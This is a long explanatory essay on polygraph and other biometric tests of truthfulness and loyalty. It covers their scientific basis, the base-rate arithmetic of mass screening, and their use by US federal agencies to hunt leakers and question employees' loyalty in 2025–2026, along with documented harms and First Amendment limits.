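# Testing loyalty and truthfulness with biometric signals: how employers and states do it, and the harms

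## How bodily responses are used to judge truthfulness and loyalty

Biometric tests of truthfulness and loyalty record a person's bodily responses and use them to decide whether that person is lying, hiding knowledge or likely to betray an employer or a state. They depend on changes that a person cannot fully control, such as those in sweating, pulse, pupil size or brain activity. The best known instrument is the polygraph, or lie detector, which records breathing, blood pressure or pulse, and skin conductance while a person answers questions. Between 1917 and 1925, several researchers, including the psychologist William Marston, reported that blood pressure rose when people lied. Police forces and security agencies now use polygraphs to investigate particular crimes, vet applicants and re-examine people already in sensitive jobs.

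Newer techniques measure signals from the voice, face, eyes or brain. The US government's term "credibility assessment" covers these as well as the polygraph. A Defense Department directive introduced the term in January 2007 for judging truthfulness from physiological or behavioural measures, as the Federation of American Scientists reported in *DoD Adds “Credibility Assessment” to Polygraph Program*. The directive gives the aim as testing "the agreement between an individual's memories and statements". This describes testing claims about the past, but does not obviously cover loyalty, which agencies and employers also try to test.

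The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) is the standard review of the evidence. The Council, part of the US National Academies, asked a committee of scientists to examine the polygraph research, with particular attention to screening security staff.

### From signal to verdict

An examiner or a computer program presents a stimulus, usually a question but sometimes a word, an image or a recording. A sensor records the person's bodily response, and a scoring rule turns that record into a number. If the number passes a threshold that someone chose beforehand, the employer or state agency acts on the result, for example by interviewing the person again, refusing a clearance or firing them.

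According to the National Research Council, the theory behind the polygraph is that lying causes psychological arousal, which in turn causes physiological arousal. The instrument records the physiological arousal, and the examiner scores the record to reach a judgement. That judgement is only as reliable as the least reliable of these steps. People differ considerably in how their bodies express arousal, there is little evidence that lying means the same thing psychologically to everyone, and many states other than deception cause arousal.

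In the most familiar scoring system, an examiner compares the responses to an accusing question and another question, marking each bodily measure between +3 and −3. The examiner adds up the marks for all the comparisons. A total beyond one cut-off counts as deceptive, a total beyond another counts as truthful, and anything in between is inconclusive. Some agencies use software instead, partly because fatigue, stress and prejudice can sway a human scorer, as *Development of a Deep-Learning-Based Computerized Scoring Algorithm* (2025) notes. One such program, PolyScore, removes the traces of movement and deep breathing, extracts features from the signals and feeds them into a statistical model. The National Research Council found no good evidence that the programs available at the time were more accurate than traditional scoring.

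The National Research Council describes the threshold for failing a test as a policy choice. For a test of any given accuracy, setting the threshold to miss fewer liars produces more false positives (truthful or loyal people whom the test marks as deceptive or disloyal), and setting it to reduce false positives misses more liars. Examiners also differ in how readily they judge people guilty. In a 1981 experiment by Szucko and Kleinmuntz, six experienced interpreters rated the same 30 polygraph charts, half of them from innocent people, on an eight-point scale of confidence in guilt. With the same threshold for all six, the most cautious interpreter would have judged 27 per cent of the innocent people guilty, and the least cautious 76 per cent.

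### What the sensors measure

Skin conductance is how easily a small current passes through the skin, and it rises with sweating. Pulse, blood pressure and breathing change with fear and effort, but also with attention. When people recognise a significant item, their breathing tends to become shallower and their heartbeat slower, according to *Neural Signals Associated with Orienting Response and Arousal Inhibition* (2024). The older theory of lying as fear instead predicts a rise in pulse and blood pressure. The same measurement can therefore be interpreted in opposite ways, depending on the theory behind the test.

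The pupil widens when something catches a person's attention. Voice analysis looks for tremor or other features thought to accompany stress, and face analysis looks for expressions and small movements. A camera can also estimate heartbeat from tiny colour changes in video of the skin, a technique called remote photoplethysmography. Electroencephalography, or EEG, records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. In this field it is mainly used to detect the P300, a brain wave that appears roughly 300 milliseconds after a rare and meaningful stimulus. Because a single P300 is hard to distinguish from background activity, examiners repeat the stimuli and average the recordings, but tiredness or a chance fluctuation in attention can still produce a false positive, as *Concealed information revealed by involuntary eye movements on the fringe of awareness* (2020) points out.

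All of these signals reflect arousal, attention or recognition rather than lying itself. The National Research Council found no bodily response unique to deception, and considered that most proposed alternatives to the polygraph, including measures of brain function, share its theoretical weakness. An innocent person may react strongly to an accusation because it is frightening, because they have been falsely accused before, or because the examiner seems suspicious. Some evidence also suggests that truthful members of stigmatised groups show the responses that examiners expect of liars. This matters for loyalty tests because the groups whose loyalty a state doubts are often ones it stigmatises.

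### Three test designs

The comparison question test, the usual design in American screening and criminal work, compares responses to accusing ("relevant") questions with responses to "comparison" questions meant to make anyone uncomfortable. According to the National Research Council, the examiner first interviews the person, goes through the questions, and often tries to convince the person that the instrument catches every lie. Sometimes this includes a demonstration in which the person lies about something trivial and the examiner "detects" it. Some of these demonstrations involve deceiving the person. The examiner then attaches the sensors and asks the relevant questions ("Did you rob the bank on Friday?") among comparison questions such as "Have you ever stolen a small object from your place of work?" Most people have done something of the kind and feel uneasy denying it. In theory,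 an innocent person will worry more about the comparison questions and a guilty person more about the relevant ones, so a stronger response to the relevant questions counts as a sign of deception.

The problem is that assumption about the innocent. "Have you committed espionage?" may well alarm a loyal weapons scientist more than a question about petty theft, because being disbelieved about espionage has much worse consequences. In *The Polygraph*, a debate published by CREST, a British research centre on security threats, a critic of the method argues that a direct question about a murder provokes a strong reaction in both guilty and innocent people.

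The National Research Council drew on 57 polygraph studies, nearly all about specific incidents and many using mock crimes, and concluded that such tests separate lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection". It measured accuracy on an index from 0.5 (guessing) to 1.0 (a perfect test), which can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen liar scores as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truth-teller. The median in the laboratory data was 0.86. The committee thought accuracy was lower in the field and lower still in screening.

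Supporters of the polygraph dispute this. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test*, pooled 138 datasets and concluded that the test "can be accurate" and that laboratory results do carry over to the field. They also found that results were better when the people tested were more motivated, which would suggest that low-stakes experiments understate accuracy, whereas the committee thought they overstate it. One of the three was affiliated with Converus, which sells lie detection tests. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar, in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), had judged that the quality of the research had changed little since 2003 and that the Council's conclusions still stood. Both sides agree that the test does better than chance, but they disagree about how far to trust the studies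 that estimate its accuracy.

The concealed information test has a narrower aim, which is to find out whether a person recognises a detail that only someone involved would know. The examiner needs such a detail and several false alternatives that would seem equally plausible to an outsider. In a theft, the question might be how much money was taken: $10, $20, $30, $40 or $50? A person who knows the answer tends to show an orienting response, the automatic shift of attention that makes someone at a noisy party turn round at the sound of their own name. An innocent person has no reason to react to one sum more than another, and will react most strongly to the right one by luck one time in five. With five separate questions, the chance of reacting most strongly to the correct item every time is

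(1/5)⁵ = 1/3,125 = 0.00032,

or about three in ten thousand, as the National Research Council calculates. The figure assumes that the questions are independent and that the person has not picked up the details from a newspaper or an earlier interrogation.

This design has wider scientific support. A pooled analysis by Ben-Shakhar and Elaad, cited in *Effects of Mood on Psychophysiological Detection of Concealed Information* (2023), found that skin conductance separated people with guilty knowledge from people without it by 1.55 standard deviations, a large gap. Japanese investigators carry out about 5,000 of these tests a year, according to *Eye see through you! Eye tracking unmasks concealed face recognition despite countermeasures* (2019), which also cites one field report with no false positives. However, almost all of the evidence comes from young, healthy university students, according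 to Orthey, Tsuyama and colleagues in *The effect of age-related decline in physiological activity* (2026). Recognizing a detail also doesn't prove guilt, since a witness may know what the weapon was. The design is usually no help for screening, because an examiner who is not investigating a particular event has no secret detail to ask about.

The remaining design measures reactions to political or patriotic material rather than to accusations or secrets. An examiner shows the person a slogan, a leader's speech, a flag or a party text, along with neutral material for contrast, and records skin conductance, pupil size, facial movement or EEG. Software compares the two sets of responses, or compares the person with others whom the organisation already regards as loyal, and gives a score for attention, emotion or agreement. Researchers have tried in experiments to infer political attitudes from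 bodily responses in roughly this way. However, the signals generally do not show whether the person approves or disapproves of the material. An orienting response marks a stimulus as significant, but a leader's portrait may be significant to a devoted follower and to a dissident for opposite reasons, and a loyal employee who has sat through the same speech many times may hardly respond at all. Facial expression might help to distinguish approval from dislike, but it is also the signal that people can most easily fake.

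### Why loyalty is harder to test than a statement of fact

A test of whether someone is telling the truth about a specific event can sometimes be checked against other evidence. Whether an employee took a file home yesterday has a true answer, even if nobody can establish it, and investigators may later find the file or a camera recording. A loyalty score usually cannot be checked against any independent truth, because loyalty is a disposition to act in certain ways in circumstances that may never arise. Past conduct and private opinions do not settle the matter, since someone who has betrayed nothing may still do so, and someone who despises the government may keep its secrets for a whole career.

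A National Research Council committee found no stable agreement, in any agency that used the polygraph to screen staff, on what the test was supposed to detect. It reports that 85 of the first 2,000 employees tested by the US Department of Energy showed a "significant response" to questions about espionage, sabotage and similar acts. All 85 were cleared after they admitted minor lapses, such as "pillow talk" with a partner. Officials told the committee that the programme was looking for serious breaches. By that standard, all 85 were false positives, unless some were hiding something worse. Yet the examiners seemed to count the admissions as successes. If minor lapses count, the test failed whenever it passed an employee who had committed one, and the committee had heard repeatedly that almost everyone with a clearance had done so.

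When vetting applicants, an employer must also predict whether they will betray a trust they do not yet hold, but can ask only about different conduct in the past, such as drug use. The committee found no worked-out theory connecting such conduct to later betrayal. It suggested a simple check of whether the polygraph scores of people who were hired correlated with their later security violations, but knew of no study that had done this.

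JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, studied the same question for the Pentagon. Its report, *Quest for Truth* (Keller-McNulty, Breaker and colleagues, 2008), accepted that polygraph tests about a specific incident do better than chance, but found no scientific evidence that anyone could detect or infer future behaviour, including intent.

### The arithmetic of mass screening

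Even a good test performs badly when it searches a large group for something rare. Three quantities determine the result. The base rate, p, is the proportion of the tested people who really have what the test looks for. The sensitivity, s, is the proportion of those people whom the test flags. The false positive rate, f, is the proportion of everyone else whom it also flags. The share of flagged people who are really guilty is then

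share guilty = (s × p) / [(s × p) + (f × (1 − p))].

The numerator covers the guilty people flagged, and the denominator covers everyone flagged. Statisticians call the result the positive predictive value.

The National Research Council illustrated the point with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, 10 of them spies, so that p is 0.001. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, better than it thought polygraph screening could achieve. With the threshold low enough to catch 80 per cent of the spies, the test also flags 16 per cent of loyal staff:

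(0.8 × 0.001) / [(0.8 × 0.001) + (0.16 × 0.999)] ≈ 0.005.

About one in 200 flagged employees is a spy. Raising the threshold clears most of the loyal employees who would otherwise be flagged, but it also clears most of the spies.

| Threshold | Spies flagged | Loyal staff flagged | Share of flagged who are spies | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of spies | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% | 2 |
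| Catches 50% of spies | 5 | 340 | 1.4% | 5 |
| Catches 20% of spies | 2 | 39 | 4.9% | 8 |

Recalculation confirms the counts apart from two small discrepancies, neither of which changes the argument. At the lowest threshold, the table implies that 200 loyal people are flagged for every spy caught, but an appendix to the same work gives 208. The difference is mostly due to rounding, since the statistical model behind both figures yields a false positive rate of about 16.6 per cent and the table uses 16. The text also says the strictest version of the test is correct in 9,959 cases, but that is the number of people who pass. The test is correct in 9,953 cases, with 2 spies flagged and 9,951 loyal employees cleared.

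Those 9,953 correct results would support a claim of "99.5 per cent accuracy", but such a claim can mean very little, because a manager who tested nobody and declared the whole workforce loyal would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. A modest improvement in the technology would not help much. For half of the flagged employees to be spies, a test that caught eight of the ten spies could flag only 8 of the 9,990 loyal staff, which would mean cutting the false positive rate from 16 per cent to 0.08 per cent. With a lower accuracy index of 0.80, the test would flag 452 loyal people for each spy it caught.

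The same test looks far better in a criminal inquiry. If half of 10,000 suspects are guilty, the lowest threshold flags 4,800 people, of whom 4,000 (83 per cent) are guilty. A police officer may therefore have good reason to trust a test that would be nearly useless for screening a ministry's staff. An organisation can also improve its apparent results, without getting any better at finding spies, by widening the definition of disloyalty. If one employee in ten counts as disloyal, the test flags about two loyal people for each disloyal one.

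Honts and colleagues calculate that the polygraph adds information over unaided judgement at almost every base rate. Unaided, people correctly tell lies from truth only about 54 per cent of the time, according to *Influence of Stimulus Layout and Social Presence on Deception-Related Eye Movements* (2026). If Honts and colleagues are right, a polygraph result would justify looking further, but not acting on the result alone. Doctors also screen for rare conditions with imperfect tests, but they normally have a more accurate test for the people who screen positive. The National Research Council noted that no such follow-up test exists for the polygraph. It advised that agencies, if they screened at all, should treat a bad result only as a trigger for detailed investigation.

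### Three kinds of covert testing

In an ordinary polygraph examination, the person being tested can see the sensors and knows what they are for. Covert testing hides the sensors, their purpose or what the tester infers from the readings.

A sensor can be hidden, so that people do not know they are being measured. For example, a camera in a corridor or an interview room might estimate their pulse as they walk or talk. In 2008, Keller-McNulty and colleagues considered whether soldiers could use such methods to pick out disguised fighters, and found no compelling evidence that remote monitoring of physiological signals worked in the field. The purpose can also be hidden, so that people see the device but have a false or incomplete idea of why it is there. An employer might describe a headset as a check on tiredness and use it to gauge reactions to company announcements. Finally, a later use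 can be hidden, as when a firm openly records calls for training and then runs the recordings through software that scores the callers' honesty. This needs no new equipment, and people may have consented to the data collection but not to the later inference.

The comparison question test cannot be run properly in secret because it needs an interview, agreed questions and a person who understands what is at stake. People who do not know they are being tested also cannot explain that they were ill, frightened or thinking of something else, or contest the score.

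### The bogus pipeline

Many officials who defend the polygraph point less to its charts than to what people say during the examination. The Defense Department told Congress about employees who had passed earlier interviews and background investigations, then disclosed important information in a polygraph examination, mostly in conversation with the examiner. The National Research Council did not doubt these accounts, but objected that they do not show that the polygraph can detect a lie.

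Psychologists have used a technique called the bogus pipeline to separate the effect of believing in a lie detector from the effect of what it measures. They connect people to an impressive-looking but non-working machine, tell them it is a lie detector, and ask embarrassing questions. In a 1978 experiment by Quigley-Fernandez and Tedeschi, which the National Research Council recounts, students received improper advance information about a classroom test, and the researchers later asked whether they had received any. Of the 20 students connected to the machine, 13 admitted it, compared with one of the 20 questioned without it. Because the machine measured nothing, belief in it must account for the difference. The experiment was small and the stakes were low. Every student also had something to admit, so the results do not show how often an innocent person would confess under the same pressure.

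A polygraph test can produce true confessions without being valid. The National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily to a working polygraph than to a bogus one. Admissions made before the sensors are attached cannot depend on the charts. An admission supports the measurement only if it results from a correctly read response, and the council's committee knew of no data on how many admissions do.

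Belief that the test works may also deter people. Someone who expects to be caught may decline a sensitive post or decide against selling a secret. The committee thought some deterrent benefit likely, though it found no direct research on it. Deterrence and confessions both depend on people knowing about the test, so a covert test can be justified only by its accuracy. They also depend on people not knowing the test's limits. A trained spy who knows those limits has little reason to confess, and a nervous but loyal employee who has read about false positives may have more reason to be afraid.

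## Polygraph tests of United States federal staff for leaks and loyalty

The US Defense Department uses the polygraph mainly to screen applicants and staff, rather than to question criminal suspects. It carried out 43,434 tests in 2011, according to an internal study that a newspaper reporter obtained and the Federation of American Scientists summarised. The total included 10,824 tests at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, and 8,404 at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites. Excluding those two agencies, the department carried out 24,206 tests, more than double the 11,566 it had reported to Congress about a decade earlier.

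The FBI began testing all applicants in 1994. It started screening serving staff in certain posts after it arrested one of its agents, Robert Hanssen, in 2001 for spying for Moscow. The bureau gave 78 per cent more screening tests in the 2005 financial year than in 2002, according to *Use of Polygraph Examinations in the Department of Justice*, a report by the department's Office of the Inspector General. A 1988 law stops most private employers from screening staff with polygraphs, but it exempts the government.

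### What happens in a screening test

A federal screening test begins with the usual interview about the questions. Agencies use a counterintelligence test for access to the most secret material. It covers topics such as espionage, sabotage, terrorism, unreported foreign contacts and the disclosure of classified information. The FBI also asks about drug use and criminal history.

Polygraph questions about leaks to the press predate the present administration. In 2012 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, expanded the use of polygraphs against leakers after news reports about secret operations, according to POGO's *Intelligence Chief Uses Unreliable Lie Detector Technology to Plug Media Leaks*. Guidance that his office issued in 2015 requires examiners to define an unauthorised disclosure before the test begins, and to explain that an unauthorised recipient can include "any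 member of the media", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New DNI Guidance on Polygraph Testing Against Leaks*.

The person taking the test answers yes or no. At the FBI, an analyst then studies the recording and decides whether it indicates deception or is inconclusive. Someone with an inconclusive result can retake the test the next day. Officials describe this procedure in a ProPublica investigation, which Defense One republished as *FBI Director Kash Patel waived polygraph tests for deputy, senior staff*. They add that nobody technically passes or fails, but an inconclusive result does not meet the bureau's standard for a job or a clearance.

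Most Defense Department screening tests produce no "significant response" to the relevant questions. When one does, the examiner asks the person to explain it, and many people then disclose something discrediting about themselves. If the person cannot or will not explain the response satisfactorily, the department may test them repeatedly, and may also put them on conditional access if they already hold a clearance.

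In Defense One's *The Trump administration’s lie-detector campaign is more likely to hurt than help*, a former CIA officer describes how polygraph tests draw admissions from applicants. An examiner suggests that the chart shows an anomaly, and a strong candidate volunteers a minor security lapse, an undeclared relationship or drug use from decades ago. These details may not disqualify the candidate, but they change how far the agency trusts them. The officer also knew of agencies that had halted clearances because of strong reactions to questions about drugs or foreign contacts, without documenting disqualifying conduct.

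### The FBI under Kash Patel

Kash Patel, who became director of the FBI in February 2025, directed the bureau in April to begin using polygraphs to identify the sources of leaks, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2025), which records actions against journalists. The FBI confirmed to the broadcaster NPR that it was testing employees who might have given information to the press (Michigan Public, *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers*, 2025).

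Most of the evidence that examiners asked about loyalty to Patel himself comes from unnamed sources. In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the bureau had questioned dozens of employees, and that one senior employee was asked whether they had made negative remarks about Patel. The bureau interviewed another while trying to find out who had told journalists about Patel's unusual request for a service weapon. Marcus, in *The FBI is using lie detectors to test employee loyalty*, summarised the report and noted that the FBI declined to comment, citing personnel matters. Several former employees later told ProPublica, also anonymously, that examiners had asked senior staff about negative comments. The two newsrooms may have spoken to some of the same people.

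Michael Feinberg, a senior agent in the FBI's office in Norfolk, Virginia, until spring 2025, has said publicly that the bureau threatened him with a polygraph over his friendship with Peter Strzok. Strzok had worked on the investigation into possible links between Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and Russia, and the FBI later fired him over messages critical of Trump. Feinberg resigned without taking the test.

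A second round of reports came in May 2026, after *The Atlantic* published allegations about Patel's drinking and absences, which he denies and has sued over. The news channel MS NOW reported on 7 May that Patel had told over two dozen members of his security detail and some other employees to take polygraphs. At a Senate hearing on 12 May he denied it, saying, "I don't order any polygraph tests." Several people familiar with the tests told the *New York Times* that he had ordered them, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FBI Director Kash Patel targets press* (2026). If he meant that he never orders polygraphs, the denial is hard to reconcile with his instruction of April 2025. It remains unresolved whether he personally ordered the tests in May 2026, since unnamed officials say he did and he says he did not.

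ProPublica reported in late 2025 that Patel had granted polygraph waivers to three new senior staff: his deputy director, Dan Bongino; Marshall Yates, who dealt with Congress; and Nicole Rucker, Patel's personal assistant. Officials said that Yates and Rucker had not passed their tests. ProPublica could not establish whether Bongino had taken one, and a former official said that his waiver might have been granted in advance. Other former officials could not remember any comparable official receiving a waiver and then a top secret clearance.

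The FBI denied that the three had failed polygraphs. It first argued that they did not need the test because they were political appointees, but four lawyers with national security experience told ProPublica that such appointees are not exempt. The bureau's hiring guidelines list a polygraph as a preliminary requirement for employment. In September 2025, Senator Dick Durbin asked Patel whether he or the attorney general had granted a waiver to anyone on his senior team. Patel replied, "I have to get back to you." The waivers are well reported, but no public document confirms them.

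### Homeland Security and the CISA dispute

Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem promised in March 2025 to increase polygraph tests of employees who might be leaking information about operations, according to NewsNation's *Pentagon is the latest agency to announce a leak investigation*. The acting head of the department's disaster agency also reportedly had to take one (McHardy, 2026, *Trump DOJ’s Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists*).

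The department's most contentious test screened an official for access to intelligence and was unrelated to press leaks. Madhu Gottumukkala was acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect government networks and critical infrastructure. In summer 2025 he sought access to a highly restricted intelligence programme that requires officials to pass a counterintelligence polygraph. Politico reported in December 2025, citing five current officials and one former official, that he had failed the test in July.

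On 1 August the department suspended access to classified information for the staff who had arranged the test, accusing them of giving Gottumukkala false information about whether he needed a polygraph. On 4 August it placed them on leave. Thompson, Himes and Swalwell (2025), three Democratic members of Congress who wrote to Noem about the case, counted six career employees, though later accounts give slightly different numbers.

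Homeland Security did not deny that a test took place. Its spokeswoman said Gottumukkala "did not fail a sanctioned polygraph test" and that staff had misled the agency's new leadership by arranging an "unsanctioned" one, according to Fox News' *Sen. John Kennedy wonders whether a polygraph test would 'explode'*. Gottumukkala told Congress in January 2026 that he had not failed, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

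In February the department moved him to another post. In March five Democratic members of Congress wrote to two inspectors general to request an investigation (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw, 2026). They said he had failed two tests and asked whether CISA had notified the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, as the rules require after a failure. Later that month the department closed its own investigation and cleared the staff, according to two unnamed officials quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *DHS drops investigation into former acting CISA chief’s failed polygraph exam* (2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the inquiry had ended.

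The suspensions, the leave and the end of the inquiry are well documented. The test result is not public, and even a confirmed failure would not show that Gottumukkala had lied or posed a risk. In Federal News Network's *Why agencies still use polygraphs and what a recent failure means*, Dan Meyer, a national security lawyer and former intelligence watchdog official, argued that the department should have settled whether Gottumukkala needed the test before he took it. Meyer said that such requirements depend on the post and that there should be no special exceptions.

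### The Pentagon and the Justice Department

The Pentagon's leak inquiry began with a memo of 21 March 2025 in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's chief of staff allowed for the use of polygraphs. Hegseth's team started testing people around him in April. One military aide received an inconclusive result and later became a senior adviser. *Hegseth team told to stop polygraph tests after complaint to White House* (Lamothe and Nakashima) reports that the tests stopped after another adviser, Patrick Weaver, complained to the White House that he might be next. The memo is on the record, but the account of the White House's intervention comes from unnamed officials.

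That autumn the *Washington Post* obtained draft memos for a much larger programme. One would have required more than 5,000 people in the defence secretary's office and the Joint Staff to sign agreements not to release non-public information without approval. Another would have introduced random polygraphs for those with access to classified information. The nondisclosure memo was unsigned and undated, and an official said it was still under discussion, according to the story, which The Philadelphia Inquirer carried as *Pentagon plans widespread random polygraphs, NDAs to stanch leaks* (2025). One former senior official saw "some goodness" in the idea but thought its real purpose was to frighten people out of talking to the press.

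The tests reported in 2026 were part of an inquiry into leaks about US munitions shortages during the war with Iran. In August investigators tested roughly 50 members of the Joint Staff, including officers and civilians, and asked whether they had given unauthorised information to journalists. *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report for this account. *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (CBS News, 2026) reports that those tested over the summer included some of the highest-ranking officers in the armed forces. The sources were again anonymous, but a Pentagon spokesperson said protecting classified information was critical to national security.

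This inquiry had a stronger security rationale than questions about a director's reputation. The leaked details were highly classified, few people had access to them, and one official told CBS News of a concern that someone might be working for a foreign intelligence service. Two sources said nobody had failed the questions about leaking to the media. The leaker may have been outside the group tested, or the test may have missed a leaker within it.

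In November 2026 Jordan Fox, the attorney general's chief of staff, reportedly told Trump's own appointees at the Justice Department that one of them was a leaker and gave that person 48 hours to confess, after which they could all face polygraphs. McHardy attributes the account to Bloomberg. A department spokesperson defended the warning on the record, saying that people who undermined the department's mission "should be put on notice". Like the bogus pipeline, such an ultimatum relies on people believing that the polygraph works.

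### How a security test becomes a loyalty test

An examiner can use the same polygraph to ask questions that bear on security to different degrees. Espionage and giving classified information to a reporter are crimes no matter who runs an agency. The connection with security is weaker when the information is unclassified. *Trump Administration Using Polygraphs to Investigate Unclassified Leaks* cites a May 2025 Reuters report, sourced to nine current and former federal employees, that officials were using polygraphs to find the sources of even minor leaks. Asking whether an employee has criticized the director has even less to do with security, because someone who dislikes the director can still keep secrets, and a spy has good reason to praise the director to avoid suspicion.

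It is also a poor polygraph question. Most people complain about their superiors at some time, and few would be comfortable denying it to their employer, so the question resembles a comparison question. A strong reaction might reflect real criticism, fear of an unfair accusation, or embarrassment about an old joke. If nearly everyone has complained, the test will often be right about the people it flags, but they will be ordinary employees rather than threats.

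Federal examiners had gone beyond security questions before. A Defense Department training manual from the Reagan years included questions about sexual acts and abortion, according to *Trump & Co’s Polygraph Pandemonium* (2025), and the department withdrew it after a journalist revealed the contents. Those questions were at least arguably connected to blackmail, the usual reason for asking security staff about their private lives, whereas questions about criticism of a superior protect the superior.

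The consequences of a test can depend on whom it affects. If the reporting is right, FBI appointees close to the administration kept their jobs without clearing a test that ordinary applicants must clear, and the White House halted the Pentagon's tests after a trusted aide objected. CISA suspended staff for arranging a test of its acting director. These cases suggest that senior officials treated the polygraph as negotiable when it threatened people they trusted. An agency that believed the test could find spies would have little reason to exempt those with the widest access to secrets. The cases do not prove that there was a single policy of testing for political loyalty, and the 2026 threats show that appointees are not immune.

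### People harmed by screening

In autumn 1999 Daniel King, a Navy cryptologist, took a routine polygraph and did not get a clear result. Navy investigators therefore questioned him for weeks, in very long sessions, until he signed a confession saying he had sent secret material to the Russian embassy. He retracted the confession, which was the main evidence against him. The Navy kept him in custody for about 520 days and dropped the case in March 2001.

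Adam Ciralsky, a lawyer at the CIA, came under investigation in 1997 over suspected ties to Israel. The agency gave him polygraphs, put him on leave that autumn and later dismissed him. An internal memo contained speculation about his family's support for Israeli causes, based on its writer's impressions of wealthy Jewish friends. The CIA's director, George Tenet, accepted that some of the language in the file was inappropriate, but the agency denied antisemitism and said that Ciralsky had not been candid about his contacts. Ciralsky sued in 2000, and in 2004 an appeals court sent the case back to the trial judge on a point of procedure. His polygraph results cannot establish whether he was candid, and the memo shows how prejudice can shape the suspicions a polygraph is used to test.

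In January 2015 the *New York Times* reported on an FBI programme for staff with relatives or other connections abroad, many of whom the bureau had hired for their languages after the attacks of September 2001. The programme had grown to nearly 1,000 people, who faced more frequent polygraphs and security interviews and closer checks on their travel and communications. Some said that it had blocked promotions or assignments, while the FBI said that it did not harm careers and protected staff whom foreign governments might target. More frequent polygraphs also gave these employees a higher risk of a false positive than equally loyal colleagues outside the programme.

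The CISA employees spent more than seven months on leave before the department cleared them. Nextgov/FCW could not determine whether all of them would return, and some may have resigned. The harm came from a dispute about who should have taken a test, rather than from a measurement of the employees.

Harm from the Pentagon's leak inquiry is harder to trace to the polygraph. Hegseth dismissed three senior appointees in April 2025 and accused them of leaking, which they denied. His team had presented no evidence for the accusation when Lamothe and Nakashima reported it. Hegseth also threatened Lieutenant General Douglas Sims with a test and later passed him over for promotion, but there is no public proof that one led to the other. A former intelligence lawyer described wider fear, telling the *Washington Post* that "people are terrified" by the combination of dismissals, polygraph threats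 and leak prosecutions (republished in Stars and Stripes, 2025).

### The defence of screening polygraphs

Defenders of polygraph screening argue that it deters betrayal and draws out admissions, and that agencies have no better tool. Most can make this case without claiming that the polygraph is accurate enough to convict anyone. Meyer criticises the science but calls the polygraph "the only tool that we've got" for counterintelligence. The Pentagon has been looking for a replacement, and Meyer expects artificial intelligence to provide one.

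Admissions are the best documented benefit. Defense Department tests in 2010–11 produced 3,903 of them, ranging from security violations and undisclosed foreign contacts to serious crimes. If that figure and the 43,434 tests cover the same twelve months, there were about nine admissions for every hundred tests, though one person may have made several. The department said it would not have learned most of this information without the polygraph. But the count combines serious offences with minor infractions, and admissions do not show that the chart detected anything. An admission can also be false, as King's case shows.

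The FBI's argument that polygraphs deter spying starts with Hanssen, who spied on and off for more than two decades and never took a polygraph at the bureau. The staff screening programme that followed his arrest was meant to deter others. Testing might have deterred him, but other spies have passed polygraphs and kept spying. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991. Investigators caught him after finding that his bank deposits followed his meetings with a Soviet official. Ana Montes, a military intelligence analyst, passed one in 1994 while working for Cuba, and the FBI did not arrest her until 2001.

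Polygraph screening has also helped catch a spy. In 1995 a CIA officer, Harold Nicholson, reacted to questions about contact with foreign intelligence during routine polygraphs. Investigators looked into his finances and travel, and the FBI arrested him the following year for spying for Russia. This is close to the only use the National Research Council would allow, as a trigger for investigation. A few famous cases cannot establish how often the test works, because nobody knows how many undetected spies have passed or how many people it deterred. They do show that passing is weak evidence of loyalty, and an agency that relaxes its other checks after a pass may be worse off than one that never tested. Scientists at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs nuclear weapons components, predicted in 1999 that polygraph testing at the Energy Department would probably reduce national security,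 but an article in the professional journal *Polygraph* called screening a "valuable contribution" to it. An index kept by the Federation of American Scientists quotes both.

People can also try to beat the test by changing their responses, and examiners look for signs of this. Meyer warns against trying, or even reading about the subject, because examiners ask about that too. An honest employee who has studied the evidence on false positives may therefore seem to be preparing to deceive.

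There is little public evidence on whether polygraphs find leakers. Most leak investigations end quietly, according to the former CIA officer in Defense One, and the public rarely learns the result. The campaign site AntiPolygraph.org asserts in *Pentagon Plans Random Polygraphs for Leakers* that a polygraph has never solved a documented federal leak inquiry. One possible exception dates from 2006, when the CIA dismissed an officer, Mary McCarthy, after a polygraph in a leak inquiry. The agency said that she had admitted unauthorised contact with journalists, but her lawyer denied that she had disclosed classified information. Secrecy may hide other successes, but polygraphs suit leak inquiries better than general screening, because a leak inquiry concerns a known event and often a short list of people with access. If polygraphs have produced few public results under those conditions, there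 is less reason to expect much from randomly testing thousands of people.

### The First Amendment and the written loyalty question

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech and belief from punishment by the government, including when the government is the employer. Since the 1970s the Supreme Court has generally barred officials from dismissing public employees for their political allegiance, and in 1990 it extended the rule to hiring. The rule does not cover posts that reasonably require political agreement. Criticism of a superior has weaker protection. Courts ask whether the employee spoke as a citizen on a matter of public concern, and weigh the speech against the agency's interest in working effectively.

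A recent case tested how far the government may ask about political belief, though it concerned an essay question and involved no sensors or bodily measurements. In May 2025 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, introduced a question asking applicants how they would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities, and which one or two mattered to them. Federal workers' unions sued that November, and on 11 September 2026 Judge George O'Toole, in Massachusetts, blocked agencies from using the question while the case continues. Bracken (2026) sets out the judge's reasoning in *Court blocks OPM ‘loyalty question’ from use in agency job applications*.

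O'Toole found that the unions were likely to show that the government had "no legitimate governmental interest" in asking civil service applicants about their political beliefs, and that the question was not narrowly tailored, meaning it went further than any proper purpose required. On harm, he relied on the statement of a federal worker who had reasonably understood the question as a demand for her personal political views. Having to answer was itself an injury, so she did not need to wait for an agency to reject her.

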